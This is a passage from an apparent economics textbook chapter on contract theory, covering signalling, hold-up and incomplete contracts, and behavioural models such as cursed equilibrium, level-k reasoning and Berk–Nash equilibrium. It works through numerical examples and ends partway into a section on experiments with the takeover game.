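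To see why it holds, suppose that under some complicated rules a low-cost agent's best strategy is to bargain hard and a high-cost agent's is to settle early. Now suppose the agent instead reports its type to a machine, which plays the corresponding strategy on its behalf. An agent who gained by lying to the machine could have gained under the original rules by using the other type's strategy. But each agent was already using its best strategy, so lying can't help.

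The principal has to do most of the reasoning:

1. List the possible types and the probability of each.
2. Work out what each type would earn from every contract on a proposed menu.
3. Predict which contract each type will choose.
4. Compare the result with that of every other possible menu.

The low-cost agent only has to see that 16 − 9 is at least as much as 14 − 7, and to trust the principal to honour the choice. If the agent mistakenly chooses 7 units instead of 9, the agent loses nothing, but the principal's gain falls from 33.5 to 31.5.

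When several parties have private information, honesty may be a party's best policy only if the others are honest too, so each has to predict what the others will do. The proof also assumes that everyone would have found their best strategy under the original rules. If some would have made mistakes, a direct mechanism may not reproduce the outcome of those rules.

### Signals and disclosure

Sometimes the informed party acts first. In Michael Spence's model of signalling, workers use education to show employers how productive they are, even though it doesn't make them more productive. Suppose a highly productive worker is worth 20 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 10. A year of education costs the more productive worker 2 and the less productive one 4, perhaps because the less productive worker finds studying harder.

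If employers pay 20 to anyone with three years of education and 10 to everyone else, the more productive worker studies and ends up with 14 after the cost of education. Education costs the less productive worker more and would leave them with only 8, so they take the 10. Employers can infer productivity from education because only the more productive workers find it worth the cost. This requires employers to know what education costs each type of worker, and workers to foresee how employers will interpret it.

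These expectations are self-fulfilling, and others would be too. Any requirement between 2.5 and 5 years separates the workers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes another equilibrium, in which employers ignore education and pay everyone the average. If half the workers are highly productive, that average is 15, so both kinds of worker would be better off than with the three-year requirement.

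A seller who can prove quality at no cost may not need a signal. Suppose five cars are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers, and each seller can show a trustworthy inspection report. If nobody does, buyers pay the average of 3, so the sellers of the two best cars show their reports. Buyers will then pay only 2 for a car without a report, so the seller of the car worth 3 shows a report too. The average falls to 1.5, and the seller of the car worth 2 does the same. Only the worst car is left without a report, so buyers can infer that it is worth 1.

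This is the unravelling argument for voluntary disclosure, and it depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. Buyers must know that the seller has a report and could show it for free, and sellers must expect buyers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Later sections describe experiments on whether people reason this way.

### Telling hidden information from hidden action in data

If customers know their own risks better than their insurer does, those who choose more cover should have more accidents. Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, turned this prediction into a general test and applied it to French car insurance. The test checks whether, among customers who look alike to the insurer, those with more cover have more accidents. It compares similar customers to exclude risks the insurer can already see. Inexperienced drivers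 may have more accidents, for example, but an insurer that knows their experience can charge them for it, so that part of the risk isn't hidden.

Chiappori and Salanié found no evidence that drivers with more coverage had more accidents. Other studies of car insurance have found this correlation, including *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, which used a French dataset. The result can depend on how well the statistical model captures what the insurer knows. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse, for instance, attributed an earlier positive finding to an incomplete model.

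A positive correlation between cover and accidents doesn't show which problem is present. Risky drivers may buy more cover, which would be hidden information, or drivers with more cover may take less care, which would be hidden action. The absence of a correlation doesn't rule out hidden information either, because cautious people may both buy more insurance and drive more carefully, which would offset the effect of risky drivers buying more cover. One way to look for hidden action is to follow the same drivers over time. An accident usually makes the next claim more expensive for the driver, so drivers who can reduce their risk should take more care after an accident.

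Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, used an experiment to separate the two problems. A major South African lender mailed 58,000 loan offers to former clients, and the researchers randomised three features:

- **Offer rate.** This was the interest rate in the letter, which clients saw before deciding whether to borrow.
- **Contract rate.** This was the rate borrowers actually paid. As Karlan and Zinman explain, it was equal to or lower than the offer rate, and the lender revealed it only after the borrower had agreed to the offer rate.
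- **Repayment incentive.** Some borrowers also learned unexpectedly that they could get better rates on future loans if they kept up their repayments.

Suppose two groups of borrowers both pay 7 per cent interest, but one had agreed to borrow at 7 per cent and the other at 10. They face the same terms, so if the second group defaults more often, the higher offer must have attracted different people. This comparison tests for hidden information, although it also picks up borrowers who accepted a high rate because they already planned to make little effort to repay.

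Suppose both groups had agreed to 10 per cent and the lender then reduced the rate to 7 per cent for one group. The same kinds of people accepted in both groups, so any difference in default comes from the loan terms. But a lower rate also makes the loan easier to afford, so borrowers may default less without trying harder. The repayment incentive gives a cleaner test of hidden action because it increases the reward for repaying without changing what the borrower currently owes.

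Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of hidden action and weaker evidence of hidden information. But the lender already had records on the clients in the study, so hidden information may be a bigger problem when it lends to strangers.

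## Limited foresight and unfinished contracts in new institutional economics

New institutional economics studies firms, contracts and rules as responses to the cost of getting information and enforcing promises. It grew out of Ronald Coase's question, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), of why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market is costly because a buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each job. An employer avoids much of this by hiring someone who agrees, within limits, to follow instructions. Coase added that an employer can't forecast exactly what work it will need over a long period, so the contract sets the pay and leaves the details for later. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market.

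### Agency costs and opportunism

Michael Jensen and William Meckling brought hidden action into the theory of the firm in 1976 with *Theory of the Firm*, which considers a manager who owns a whole company and then sells some of the shares. Suppose the manager wants a luxurious office that costs the company 100 but is worth only 70 to the manager. A sole owner wouldn't buy it, but a manager who has sold 40 per cent of the shares bears only 60 of the cost and would. Investors who foresee this pay 40 less for their shares, so the manager ends up 30 worse off. The manager would therefore gladly pay 10 for an audit that rules out such spending.

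Jensen and Meckling divided agency costs into three parts:

- **Monitoring costs** are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent.
- **Bonding costs** are what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, such as the 10 for the audit.
- **Residual loss** is the harm from decisions that still don't serve the principal's interests. Without the audit, this is the 30 wasted on the office.

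The manager bears these costs only because investors predict the manager's behaviour correctly. Investors who never thought of the office would pay the full price for their shares and lose 40, and the manager would have no reason to offer an audit.

Oliver Williamson, who developed transaction-cost economics from the 1970s, replaced the assumption of perfect foresight with bounded rationality. He also assumed opportunism, meaning that some people will lie, conceal things or exploit loopholes when it benefits them. They can do this before signing a contract if they have hidden information, and afterwards if their actions are hidden.

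Williamson needed to assume both limited foresight and dishonesty to explain why gaps in contracts cause trouble. With unlimited foresight, even dishonest people could settle everything in advance. Honest people with limited foresight could rely on a promise to act in their joint interest if something unexpected happened.

Agency theorists mostly look for the best incentives to set before the work begins, and they assume a court will enforce them. Transaction-cost economists concentrate on what happens later, when a situation arises that the contract doesn't cover and someone has to decide what to do. Eirik Furubotn and Rudolf Richter nevertheless include principal-agent models in their textbook on new institutional economics, *Institutions and Economic Theory* (1997), alongside theories of agreements that the parties keep without a court's help.

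### Hold-up and ownership

A gap in a contract can do serious harm when one party has to invest in something that is worth much less outside the relationship. Suppose a parts maker can supply a carmaker with a part worth 60, ignoring production costs. If the parts maker spends 30 studying the carmaker's needs, it can supply a part worth 100. If the two firms could describe the better part in advance, the carmaker could promise an extra 35 for it, and both would gain.

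Now suppose they can't describe it, so they have to agree on a price once the part exists. By then the parts maker has spent the money and has no other customer for the part. If they split the value equally, the parts maker receives 50 and keeps 20 after the cost of the investment. It would have received 30 without investing, so it doesn't invest. Economists call this problem hold-up. Neither party is hiding anything, since both can see the investment and the finished part.

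The best-known example is Fisher Body, which supplied car bodies to General Motors under a long-term contract. According to *Incomplete Contracts*, General Motors' demand rose substantially in the 1920s, Fisher refused to revise the pricing formula, and General Motors bought the company. Coase later examined the history and disputed that any hold-up occurred, so the case is more useful for illustrating hold-up than as evidence of it.

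Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, explained how ownership could reduce the problem. In their theory, the owner of an asset has the right to decide how it is used wherever the contract doesn't specify. If bargaining breaks down, the owner can use the asset without the other party, which strengthens the owner's bargaining position.

Suppose the part requires a factory, and the carmaker can also invest by spending 12 on its assembly line to raise the part's value by 16. If neither party can use the factory alone, each receives half the value its investment adds. The parts maker receives 20 and the carmaker receives 8, so neither recovers the cost of its investment.

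Suppose that when the parts maker owns the factory, its investment adds 24 to what it could earn from another customer. It then receives that 24 plus half of the remaining 16 that the investment is worth to the carmaker, or 32 in total, so it invests. Suppose that when the carmaker owns the factory, the carmaker's investment adds 10 to what it could earn by running the factory with someone else. It then receives that 10 plus half of the remaining 6, or 13 in total, so it invests.

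| Owner of the factory | Who invests | Total gain after investment costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both, each with a veto | Neither | 60 |
| Carmaker | Carmaker | 64 |
| Parts maker | Parts maker | 70 |
| Either, with a complete contract | Both | 74 |

The parts maker should own the factory because its investment matters more. Ownership protects it from hold-up at the carmaker's expense, and the carmaker then doesn't invest. Economists have since used the same reasoning to explain how companies raise money, and in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) credits Grossman and Hart with the change. For example, a lender who can take control after a default has protection that no repayment schedule provides.

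### Whether limited foresight explains the gaps

If contracts covered everything, it wouldn't matter who owned the factory. Both theories therefore depend on contracts having gaps. Klein (2013) points out in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that transaction-cost economists tend to attribute the gaps to bounded rationality, whereas Grossman, Hart and Moore had no explicit explanation for them.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a contradiction in the usual justification for assuming that contracts are incomplete. Economists said that the parties couldn't describe future events in advance, yet in the same models the parties chose their investments by calculating what they would eventually earn. People who can do that already know the possible payoffs and their probabilities, so they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical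 details later.

In the factory example, the contract could let the parts maker offer any part at a price of 100 and let the carmaker accept or refuse it. Neither company has to describe the part when they sign. The carmaker would refuse a part worth less than 100, so the parts maker invests. The carmaker keeps the extra 16 from its own investment, so it invests too. The total gain is 74, the same as with a complete contract. The parts maker can pay the carmaker 33 at signing so that each ends up with 37.

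This works because the price happens to match the value of the part. For cases in which value and cost could turn out differently, Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a more general scheme:

1. Once the good can be produced, the buyer states what it is worth and the seller states what it costs to make.
2. Either party can challenge the other's statement. The challenged party pays a fine and must choose between two deals, which the challenger has designed so that only someone who had lied would prefer the second.
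3. If the challenged party chooses the second deal, the challenge succeeds. Otherwise the challenger pays a fine twice as large.
4. If nobody makes a challenge, they trade at a price that depends on the two statements.

Suppose a part is worth 100 to the buyer, who claims it is worth only 60. The seller can challenge the claim by offering the buyer a choice between buying the part for 80 and not trading. A buyer who valued the part at 60 would decline to buy, but this buyer would rather pay 80, which reveals the lie. Because each party expects the other to challenge a lie, both tell the truth. The price can then give each party the full benefit of its own investment.

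These schemes are vulnerable to renegotiation. Under the first contract, the carmaker could refuse to buy a part worth 116 at the contract price of 100 and then bargain for a lower price. If the two companies split the value equally, the carmaker would pay only 58, and the parts maker would again have no reason to invest. In Maskin's scheme, the fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who received it would gain by making a valid challenge fail. But the buyer and seller would rather share the money between themselves.

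Maskin and Tirole think that determined parties could prevent renegotiation, for instance by registering the contract publicly and including a large penalty that either party could collect by producing evidence of a second contract. But they admit that renegotiation is widespread in practice and that economists lack a good theory of why rational people allow it.

Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model designed to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. In Maskin's account of their argument, and of a similar one by Ilya Segal, if the parties face a vast number of possible situations and can't commit not to renegotiate, elaborate schemes leave them no better off than having no contract at all.

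Maskin objects that this result requires risk-neutral parties. If they are risk-averse, the contract can replace the fine with a gamble in which the challenger is equally likely to win or lose a large sum. The challenger would strongly dislike this gamble, but the other party would gain nothing from it on average and so would have no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A challenger who had made a false accusation might negotiate a way out of the gamble, but only at a high price.

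Both sides of this dispute assume that people can forecast their payoffs, so neither tests bounded rationality. The dispute does show that an inability to describe events is not enough to explain gaps in contracts. Either renegotiation must undermine the contract, or the parties' foresight must be worse than these models allow. The second explanation is plausible, since a firm that has never imagined a new technology can hardly assign probabilities to its profits from it. Maskin himself says that such forecasts may be too much to expect of people. But economists had no satisfactory way to model this kind of limited foresight at the time, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, noted that problems had to be solved before contract theorists could use the models that did exist.

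Maskin and Tirole's result also fails for the standard hidden-action model. In their example, an agent's product turns out blue if the agent worked and red if the agent shirked. The colour doesn't affect the product's value, but it shows perfectly whether the agent worked. A contract that pays only for blue products would motivate the agent without imposing any risk. If nobody foresees the colours, pay has to depend on quality, which depends partly on luck. The parties can't fix this later by reporting their payoffs, because the colour doesn't change those payoffs. Failing to think of a useful signal can therefore leave people worse off even if they foresee their possible payoffs perfectly.

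### When thinking is costly

In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008), the parties have to decide how hard to look for problems before they sign. Tirole describes them as "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They know of a standard design and know that it may be wrong, but they have to think to discover the right one. This thinking can be expensive. In British figures that Tirole cites, fees for outside advisers averaged about 3.7 per cent of the capital value of private finance deals in the National Health Service.

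Suppose the standard design is wrong for the buyer with probability 0.4. A wrong design is worth 40 less, but the seller can correct it after delivery at a cost of 10. The correction produces a net gain of 30, and the seller can demand half of it. Before signing, the buyer can spend 8b² to look for a problem, which gives a probability b of finding it if it exists. A buyer who finds it can put the right design into the contract.

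If the design is wrong, finding out in time saves the buyer the correction cost of 10 and the 15 that the seller would have demanded. But the buyer loses a discount of 5, which the seller offers on the standard design because it may lead to a profitable correction. The general condition for the buyer's choice is:

T′(b) = ρ(a + h − d)

Here T′(b) is the cost of a little more thinking, ρ the probability that the design is wrong, a the correction cost, h the amount the seller would extract and d the discount. With these numbers, 16b = 0.4 × (10 + 15 − 5), so b is one half. Of a, h and d, only a is a joint loss, since h and d just move money between the parties. The efficient choice therefore satisfies 16b = 0.4 × 10, so b is one quarter.

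The buyer thinks too much, and the contract is too complete. Thinking and corrections together cost 4 on average, no less than if the buyer hadn't thought at all. The efficient amount of thinking would reduce this to 3.5. If corrections were much more expensive, the buyer might think too little, because the seller would share the benefit. Competition among sellers gets the buyer a better price, but the buyer still worries about hold-up and so thinks just as hard.

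A seller who discovered the problem would rather stay silent and collect 15 later than mention it and save the discount of 5. The seller's silence leaves a gap in the contract. A later section covers principals who leave contracts vague so that the agent won't think of something.

Tirole's model also makes the evidence for transaction-cost economics harder to interpret. Levin and Tadelis found that American local governments tend to provide services themselves when a contract for those services would be complex. Economists usually infer that incomplete contracts encourage ownership. Tirole argues that ownership also encourages incomplete contracts, because a buyer who owns the seller's technology has less need to write a careful contract. In his model, trusting the seller to be fair has the same effect.

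The buyer and seller in this model understand each other very well. They know how likely the standard design is to be wrong, how much a mistake would cost and how they would share the gain from correcting it. The seller can't see how hard the buyer has thought but predicts it correctly, and sets the discount accordingly. Tirole points out that a buyer would do best to be bright without seeming so, but this would require the seller to misjudge the buyer, which the main model rules out.

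Patrick Bolton and Antoine Faure-Grimaud assume that thinking through a decision takes time. They call the resulting agreements "satisficing contracts", after Herbert Simon's term for settling for good enough. In their model, two parties consider a joint investment that will later require a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The parties can work out in advance when the risky action would be better, which delays the start but lets them act faster later. Or they can start at once and agree only on who will make the later choice.

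In Tirole's summary of an early version, the more impatient party may give control to the more cautious one. The cautious party then agrees to start sooner, because it can postpone its thinking without fear that the other will rush the later decision. The parties therefore leave the contract incomplete on purpose, and control rights determine who decides the rest. As in Tirole's model, conflicting interests can make the parties settle too much in advance.

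In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, the parties know all the available actions from the start and are uncertain only about the payoffs. They may run out of time to think about the project, but each knows how patient the other is and correctly predicts how the other would use control.

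## Models of a party who misreads what others do

In every model so far, each party correctly predicts what the other will do and correctly infers what the other's choice reveals. Since the 1990s, economists have built models in which a party gets one of these wrong. In most of them, the party still picks the best action given its beliefs, and only the beliefs are mistaken.

A small bargaining game shows how much the choice of model matters. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman devised it for an experiment in 1985, as a version of Akerlof's used-car market in which the buyer names the price. A seller owns a good worth v to them, where v is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The good is worth m times as much to the buyer. Both know m, but only the seller knows v. The buyer offers a price b, and the seller accepts or refuses.

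The seller accepts if v is below b, which happens with probability b. As in Akerlof's market, the goods that sell are worth half the price on average to their sellers, and therefore mb/2 to the buyer. The buyer's true average profit from offering b is:

b × (mb/2 − b) = (m/2 − 1)b²

If m is 3, the buyer's average profit is 0.5b², so a rational buyer offers 1, buys every good and earns 0.5. If m is 1.5, the average profit is −0.25b², so a rational buyer offers 0.

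### Cursed equilibrium

The winner's curse is the tendency of winning bidders in an auction to pay too much, because they overlook what the others' lower bids reveal about the prize. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this mistake into a general model. Let σ(a | t) be the true probability that another party of type t takes action a, and σ̄(a) the average of this probability over all types. A cursed party believes that type t takes action a with probability:

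χσ̄(a) + (1 − χ)σ(a | t)

The parameter χ (chi) measures the size of the mistake. At 0 the party is rational, and at 1 it is "fully cursed", meaning it sees no connection between what others do and what they know. At every value of χ, the party correctly predicts how often others take each action.

In the price-naming game, a fully cursed buyer knows that the seller will accept an offer of b with probability b, but expects a purchased good to be of average quality and so worth m/2. The buyer therefore maximises b × (m/2 − b) by offering m/4.

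With a multiple of 3, the buyer offers 0.75 and makes a true profit of 0.28, compared with 0.5 for a rational buyer. The buyer understands that a higher price would make a sale more likely, but not that it would also attract better goods. With a multiple of 1.5, the buyer offers 0.375, expecting goods worth 0.75, but gets goods worth 0.28 on average and so loses about 0.09 per purchase. Since only 37.5 per cent of offers succeed, the average loss per offer is 0.035.

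A partly cursed buyer offers χm/(4 − 2m(1 − χ)), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If χ is one half, the buyer offers 0.3 when the multiple is 1.5. At that multiple, even a slightly cursed buyer makes an offer that loses money on average. When the multiple is 3, a buyer with χ of one half offers 1, as a rational buyer would, and the mistake does harm only if χ is above two-thirds.

Cursedness makes no difference if the other party's private information does not affect one's own payoff. The principal in the earlier procurement example pays a set price for a set quantity, so it needs to predict only how many agents will choose each contract, which even a fully cursed principal can do. Cursedness can hurt an insurer, because a customer's hidden risk affects what the policy will cost.

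The model also makes some implausible predictions. If the good is worth only 0.8 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, both know there is nothing to gain from trade, yet a fully cursed buyer still offers 0.2. Eyster and Rabin considered this somewhat unlikely. They also thought that people are more likely to overlook the information in an action they have not yet observed. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) models parties who learn from actions they have seen but neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal. The buyer in the price-naming game would still make the mistake, because the seller responds only after the buyer has named a price.

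### Learning only from completed trades

The cursed buyer knows the average quality of all goods, including those that nobody sells, but many buyers learn what a good is worth only after buying it. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, modelled naive parties whose beliefs about quality must fit the behaviour of the people they trade with.

Suppose the buyer has been offering b*. The goods bought at that price were worth mb*/2 on average, and the buyer assumes that goods at any other price would be worth the same. The believed profit from offering b is then:

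b × (mb*/2 − b)

The buyer's best offer is mb*/4. In a behavioural equilibrium, the buyer has no reason to change the usual offer, b*, so b* must equal mb*/4. If m is below 4, this is true only when b* is 0.

With a multiple of 3, each new offer is three-quarters of the last. A buyer who starts at 1 finds that the goods are worth 1.5 on average and concludes that 0.75 would be a better offer. Sellers of the best goods refuse 0.75, so the average value falls to 1.125. The buyer attributes the fall to a general decline in quality instead of the lower offer, and cuts the offer to 0.56. After ten rounds it is below 0.06. If the buyer averaged over all past trades instead of only the latest ones, the offer would fall more slowly but would still approach 0.

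| Buyer | Offer if m = 3 | True average profit | Offer if m = 1.5 | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully cursed | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.375 | −0.035 |
| Learns only from completed trades | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Approaches 0 |

Both naive buyers mistakenly treat the seller's willingness to sell as unrelated to the quality of the good. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) show in *Supplement to “Berk–Nash Equilibrium”* that the only difference is that the cursed buyer learns the value of every good, while the other buyer learns only the value of goods that sell.

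Naivety can therefore cause trades that harm the buyer or prevent good trades, depending on what the buyer learns from. With a multiple of 1.5, a cursed buyer who has information about all goods stays in a market that a rational buyer would leave. Sellers gain twice as much from these trades as the buyer loses. With a multiple of 3, a naive buyer who learns only from completed trades leaves a market in which every good should change hands.

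The second buyer is also unlikely to discover the mistake. Jehiel and Mohlin point out that people who see only the quality of traded goods may find it hard to infer what higher prices would have brought.

### Expectations based on coarse statistics

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium describes people who know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each situation. Jehiel calls such a group an analogy class. In equilibrium, the expected behaviour in a class α is the true average, weighted by how often each situation arises:

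β(α) = Σ P(c)σ(c) / Σ P(c)

Here c is a situation in the class, P(c) is how often it arises, and σ(c) is how people actually behave in it. The party acts as if people followed β(α) in every situation in the class.

Suppose a lender makes 90 per cent of its loans to returning clients, of whom 95 per cent repay, and the rest to new clients, of whom half repay. If the lender puts both groups in one class, it expects 90.5 per cent of each to repay. This is right on average but far too high for new clients. The average is closer to the repayment rate of the larger group, so the lender misjudges the smaller group more.

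In the price-naming game, a buyer with a single analogy class is fully cursed. Suppose instead that the buyer knows separately how sellers of goods below 0.5 and sellers of goods above 0.5 behave on average. If the multiple is 3, this buyer makes the rational offer of 1. If the multiple is 1.5, the offer falls from 0.375 to 0.1875 and the average loss falls by three-quarters. Ever finer classes would lead to the rational offer in both cases.

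Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives three reasons why someone might have coarse classes:

- The available statistics may already combine different situations.
- Some features of a situation may be more noticeable than others.
- People may simplify on purpose, because it is easier to learn a few averages than many separate patterns.

Jehiel's parties need to know much less than those in the standard theory. They have to know their own preferences, the rules of the game, how common each type is and the average behaviour in each class, but not what the others want or how they reason.

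### Level-k reasoning

All the models above suppose that experience has taught people how others behave, at least on average. Level-k models, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the mid-1990s, describe people facing a situation for the first time. The models start from an "anchor", a simple guess about how an unthinking, level-0 party would behave. From there:

level-k action = best response to the level-(k − 1) action

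A level-1 party responds to the anchor, a level-2 party responds to a level-1 party, and so on. Each party calculates its own best response correctly but believes that others reason exactly one step less than it does.

Suppose the level-0 seller in the price-naming game asks for a random price between 0 and 1, regardless of quality. A level-1 buyer then expects an offer of b to be accepted with probability b, and expects acceptance to reveal nothing about quality, so he makes the same offers as a fully cursed buyer. A level-1 seller accepts any price above v, because that is best whatever the buyer does. A level-2 buyer expects this and makes the rational offers.

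Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, attribute this difference to where the mistake occurs in each theory. In level-k models, it is in the anchor, the starting assumption about how others behave, so further steps of reasoning can remove it, whereas a cursed party repeats the mistake at every step.

Cohen and Li also argue that people with enough experience to know how often others take each action, as cursed equilibrium assumes, should have noticed that they keep losing money. Their own model keeps the cursed mistake but does not require people to predict behaviour correctly, which makes it better suited to one-off events, such as the sale of a company. It starts with all possible actions, removes any that a cursed party would never choose, and repeats this with the actions that remain.

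### Fitting a wrong model to true data

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, put many of these mistakes into one framework. A party starts with a set of possible models of the world, which may not include the true one. A Berk–Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

1. The party's action is best given its beliefs.
2. The party believes only in those models in its set that best fit the data its own behaviour produces.

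The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q(y) is the true probability of outcome y and q_θ(y) its probability under model θ, the party ends up believing in the models that minimise:

K(θ) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/q_θ(y)]

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin. Someone who considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads will eventually become certain that the probability is 0.6. If the person considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, they will swing forever between being almost sure of one and almost sure of the other.

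In most economic problems, unlike coin tosses, people's beliefs affect the data because people act on them. In an example from the 2014 paper, an instructor praises or criticises students whose performances are pure luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the instructor criticises performances below 0, these average −0.8 and the next ones average 0, an apparent gain of 0.8. Praised students get worse by the same amount. An instructor who doesn't allow for luck concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and so begins to criticise some above-average performances too. More data won't correct this belief, because luck will keep producing the same pattern.

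A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Suppose earning an income of z takes effort that costs z²/2, and the tax on it is z²/4. The best income is 2/3. Someone who thinks the tax is a constant share of income mistakes the average rate, z/4, for the rate on the next unit, which is z/2, and earns 0.8. Someone else thinks the tax is a fixed sum plus a constant share. This is also wrong, but if income varies a little by chance, the straight line that best fits the tax has the right slope near this person's income, so they earn 2/3.

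Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If each party's set of models includes the true one and the data distinguish it from the others, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which everyone predicts everyone else correctly. Fully cursed equilibrium, analogy-based expectations and the naive form of Esponda's behavioural equilibrium are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium, with different wrong models or different data.

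### Causal graphs

Ran Spiegler represents a misspecified model as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The party knows the true long-run frequencies, but combines them according to its own diagram. If R(i) stands for the variables with arrows pointing to variable i, the party believes that the probability of a combination of values is:

p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | x_R(1)) × … × p(xₙ | x_R(n))

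Each term on the right is accurate, but the party multiplies the wrong terms because it ignores a real dependence wherever an arrow is missing.

Suppose half of a firm's salespeople are talented and win an order with probability 0.8, while the others win it with probability 0.4. Only the talented take a training course, which has no effect on sales. The true diagram has arrows from talent to the course and from talent to sales. If the firm leaves out talent and draws an arrow from the course to sales, it concludes that the course doubles the chance of success. When it sends everyone on the course, their success rate is 0.6 instead of the 0.8 the firm expected. Because the firm's actions change the frequencies from which it learns, Spiegler too looks for a steady state, in which actions follow from beliefs and produce the frequencies that support those beliefs.

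In the price-naming game, the true diagram has arrows to the sale from both the price, b, and the good's quality, v. A buyer who omits the arrow from quality multiplies p(v) by p(sale | b), so the buyer is fully cursed.

### Unawareness

Someone can also fail to think of a possibility at all. A car buyer who thinks there is no chance that a car has been in a flood will dismiss a contract clause about flood damage as irrelevant. A buyer who is unaware of that possibility will learn of it from the clause.

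A common definition treats a party as unaware of an event E if it doesn't know E and doesn't know that it doesn't know. With K for "knows" and ¬ for "not":

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

This is hard to fit into a standard model, which gives everyone the same complete list of possible states of the world. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved the problem by using several lists of varying detail. The seller's list might have four states, one for each combination of a sound or faulty engine and a car that has or hasn't been in a flood. The buyer's list has only two, a sound engine and a faulty one. The buyer can reason perfectly about those two states and may have exactly the right probabilities for them, but only the seller can think about both lists.

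In defining Berk–Nash equilibrium, Esponda and Pouzo assume that at least one of the party's models gives some probability to everything that can happen, since otherwise the party couldn't update its beliefs. The equilibrium therefore doesn't cover a buyer who discovers flood damage without ever having considered the possibility. A party can also suddenly become aware of a missing possibility when the other party mentions it.

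### Whether such models can explain anything

An economist who can freely choose a party's mistakes can make almost any behaviour look reasonable. Suppose that in the price-naming game with a multiple of 1.5, a level-1 buyer believes the level-0 seller will accept any price of at least p, regardless of quality. The buyer expects the good to be worth 0.75, and so offers exactly p if p is below that. The economist can then make any offer between 0 and 0.75 look reasonable by setting p equal to it.

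Esponda and Pouzo answer that data should constrain beliefs. In their framework, the economist specifies the party's possible models and what the party observes, and the beliefs follow from these. In the same game, the framework predicts that a buyer who treats price and quality as unrelated will offer 0.375 after seeing the value of all goods, and 0 after learning only from completed trades. An experimenter can test both predictions by controlling what buyers see.

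This still leaves the economist free to choose the set of models, and Esponda and Pouzo say researchers are only beginning to study which wrong models persist. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this question in *Which misspecifications persist?*, where models that lead to better actions spread from one generation to the next. A wrong model can persist if a rival that fits the data better leads its users to a less profitable action.

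Eyster and Rabin rely on a fixed parameter, χ. They found that every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than 0 in all the experiments they analysed, except for one condition in one experiment. This is stronger evidence than finding one value that fits better in each experiment, which is easy if the value can be chosen separately each time. But their best estimates of χ differed between experiments. They suggest that the eventual test is whether one value for each person can explain that person's behaviour in different games.

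The price-naming game allows such a test outside the original sample. A buyer who offers 0.3 when the multiple is 1.5 has a χ of one half, and so should offer 1 when the multiple is 3. No value of χ permits an offer above 0.375 when the multiple is 1.5, yet most of the buyers in Samuelson and Bazerman's experiment offered between 0.5 and 0.75, so cursedness can't fully explain their offers.

Researchers can also measure beliefs directly instead of inferring them from actions. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser show how to split a misspecified model into a rule for updating beliefs and a forecast of future beliefs. Researchers can identify the updating rule from data on what people believe.

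These replies work better for some models than for others. Cohen and Li note that level-k models leave open both the anchor and the share of people at each level. Analogy-based models leave open the choice of classes. Eyster and Rabin don't consider this a serious flaw, because economists also use judgement to decide what the parties in a standard model know and want. An experimenter can remove much of this freedom by choosing which averages the players see.

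## Experiments on whether people read information in others' choices

Economists disagree about what people overlook when they bid too much in the price-naming game. In Eyster and Rabin's account, the buyer misreads other people. Another explanation is that buyers struggle with contingent thinking, the ability to work out what would follow if some future event happened. People who find this hard will make the mistake whether or not anyone else is involved. The cause could also be inattention, since someone who never notices that a seller has stayed silent can't infer anything from the silence.

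### The takeover game

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman presented the game as a corporate takeover. In their exercise, which Thaler (1988) reprinted, the subject represents a company that plans to offer cash for all of another company's shares. In the usual version, the target's value to its current owners runs from 0 to 100 and the target is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer, so the best bid is again zero.

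Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, report that subjects typically justified bids between 50 and 75 by saying that the company was worth 50 on average, and therefore 75 to them, so a bid of about 65 would give both sides a profit. But companies that sell for 65 are worth only 48.75 on average to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of about 16 per purchase.

Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991), in *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, attributed such losses to negotiators ignoring the information in their opponents' decisions. The takeover game alone can't confirm this, because a buyer who forgets what the seller knows may make the same bid as one who has trouble with any question of the form "what will I have bought if my bid succeeds?"

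### The same game without a seller

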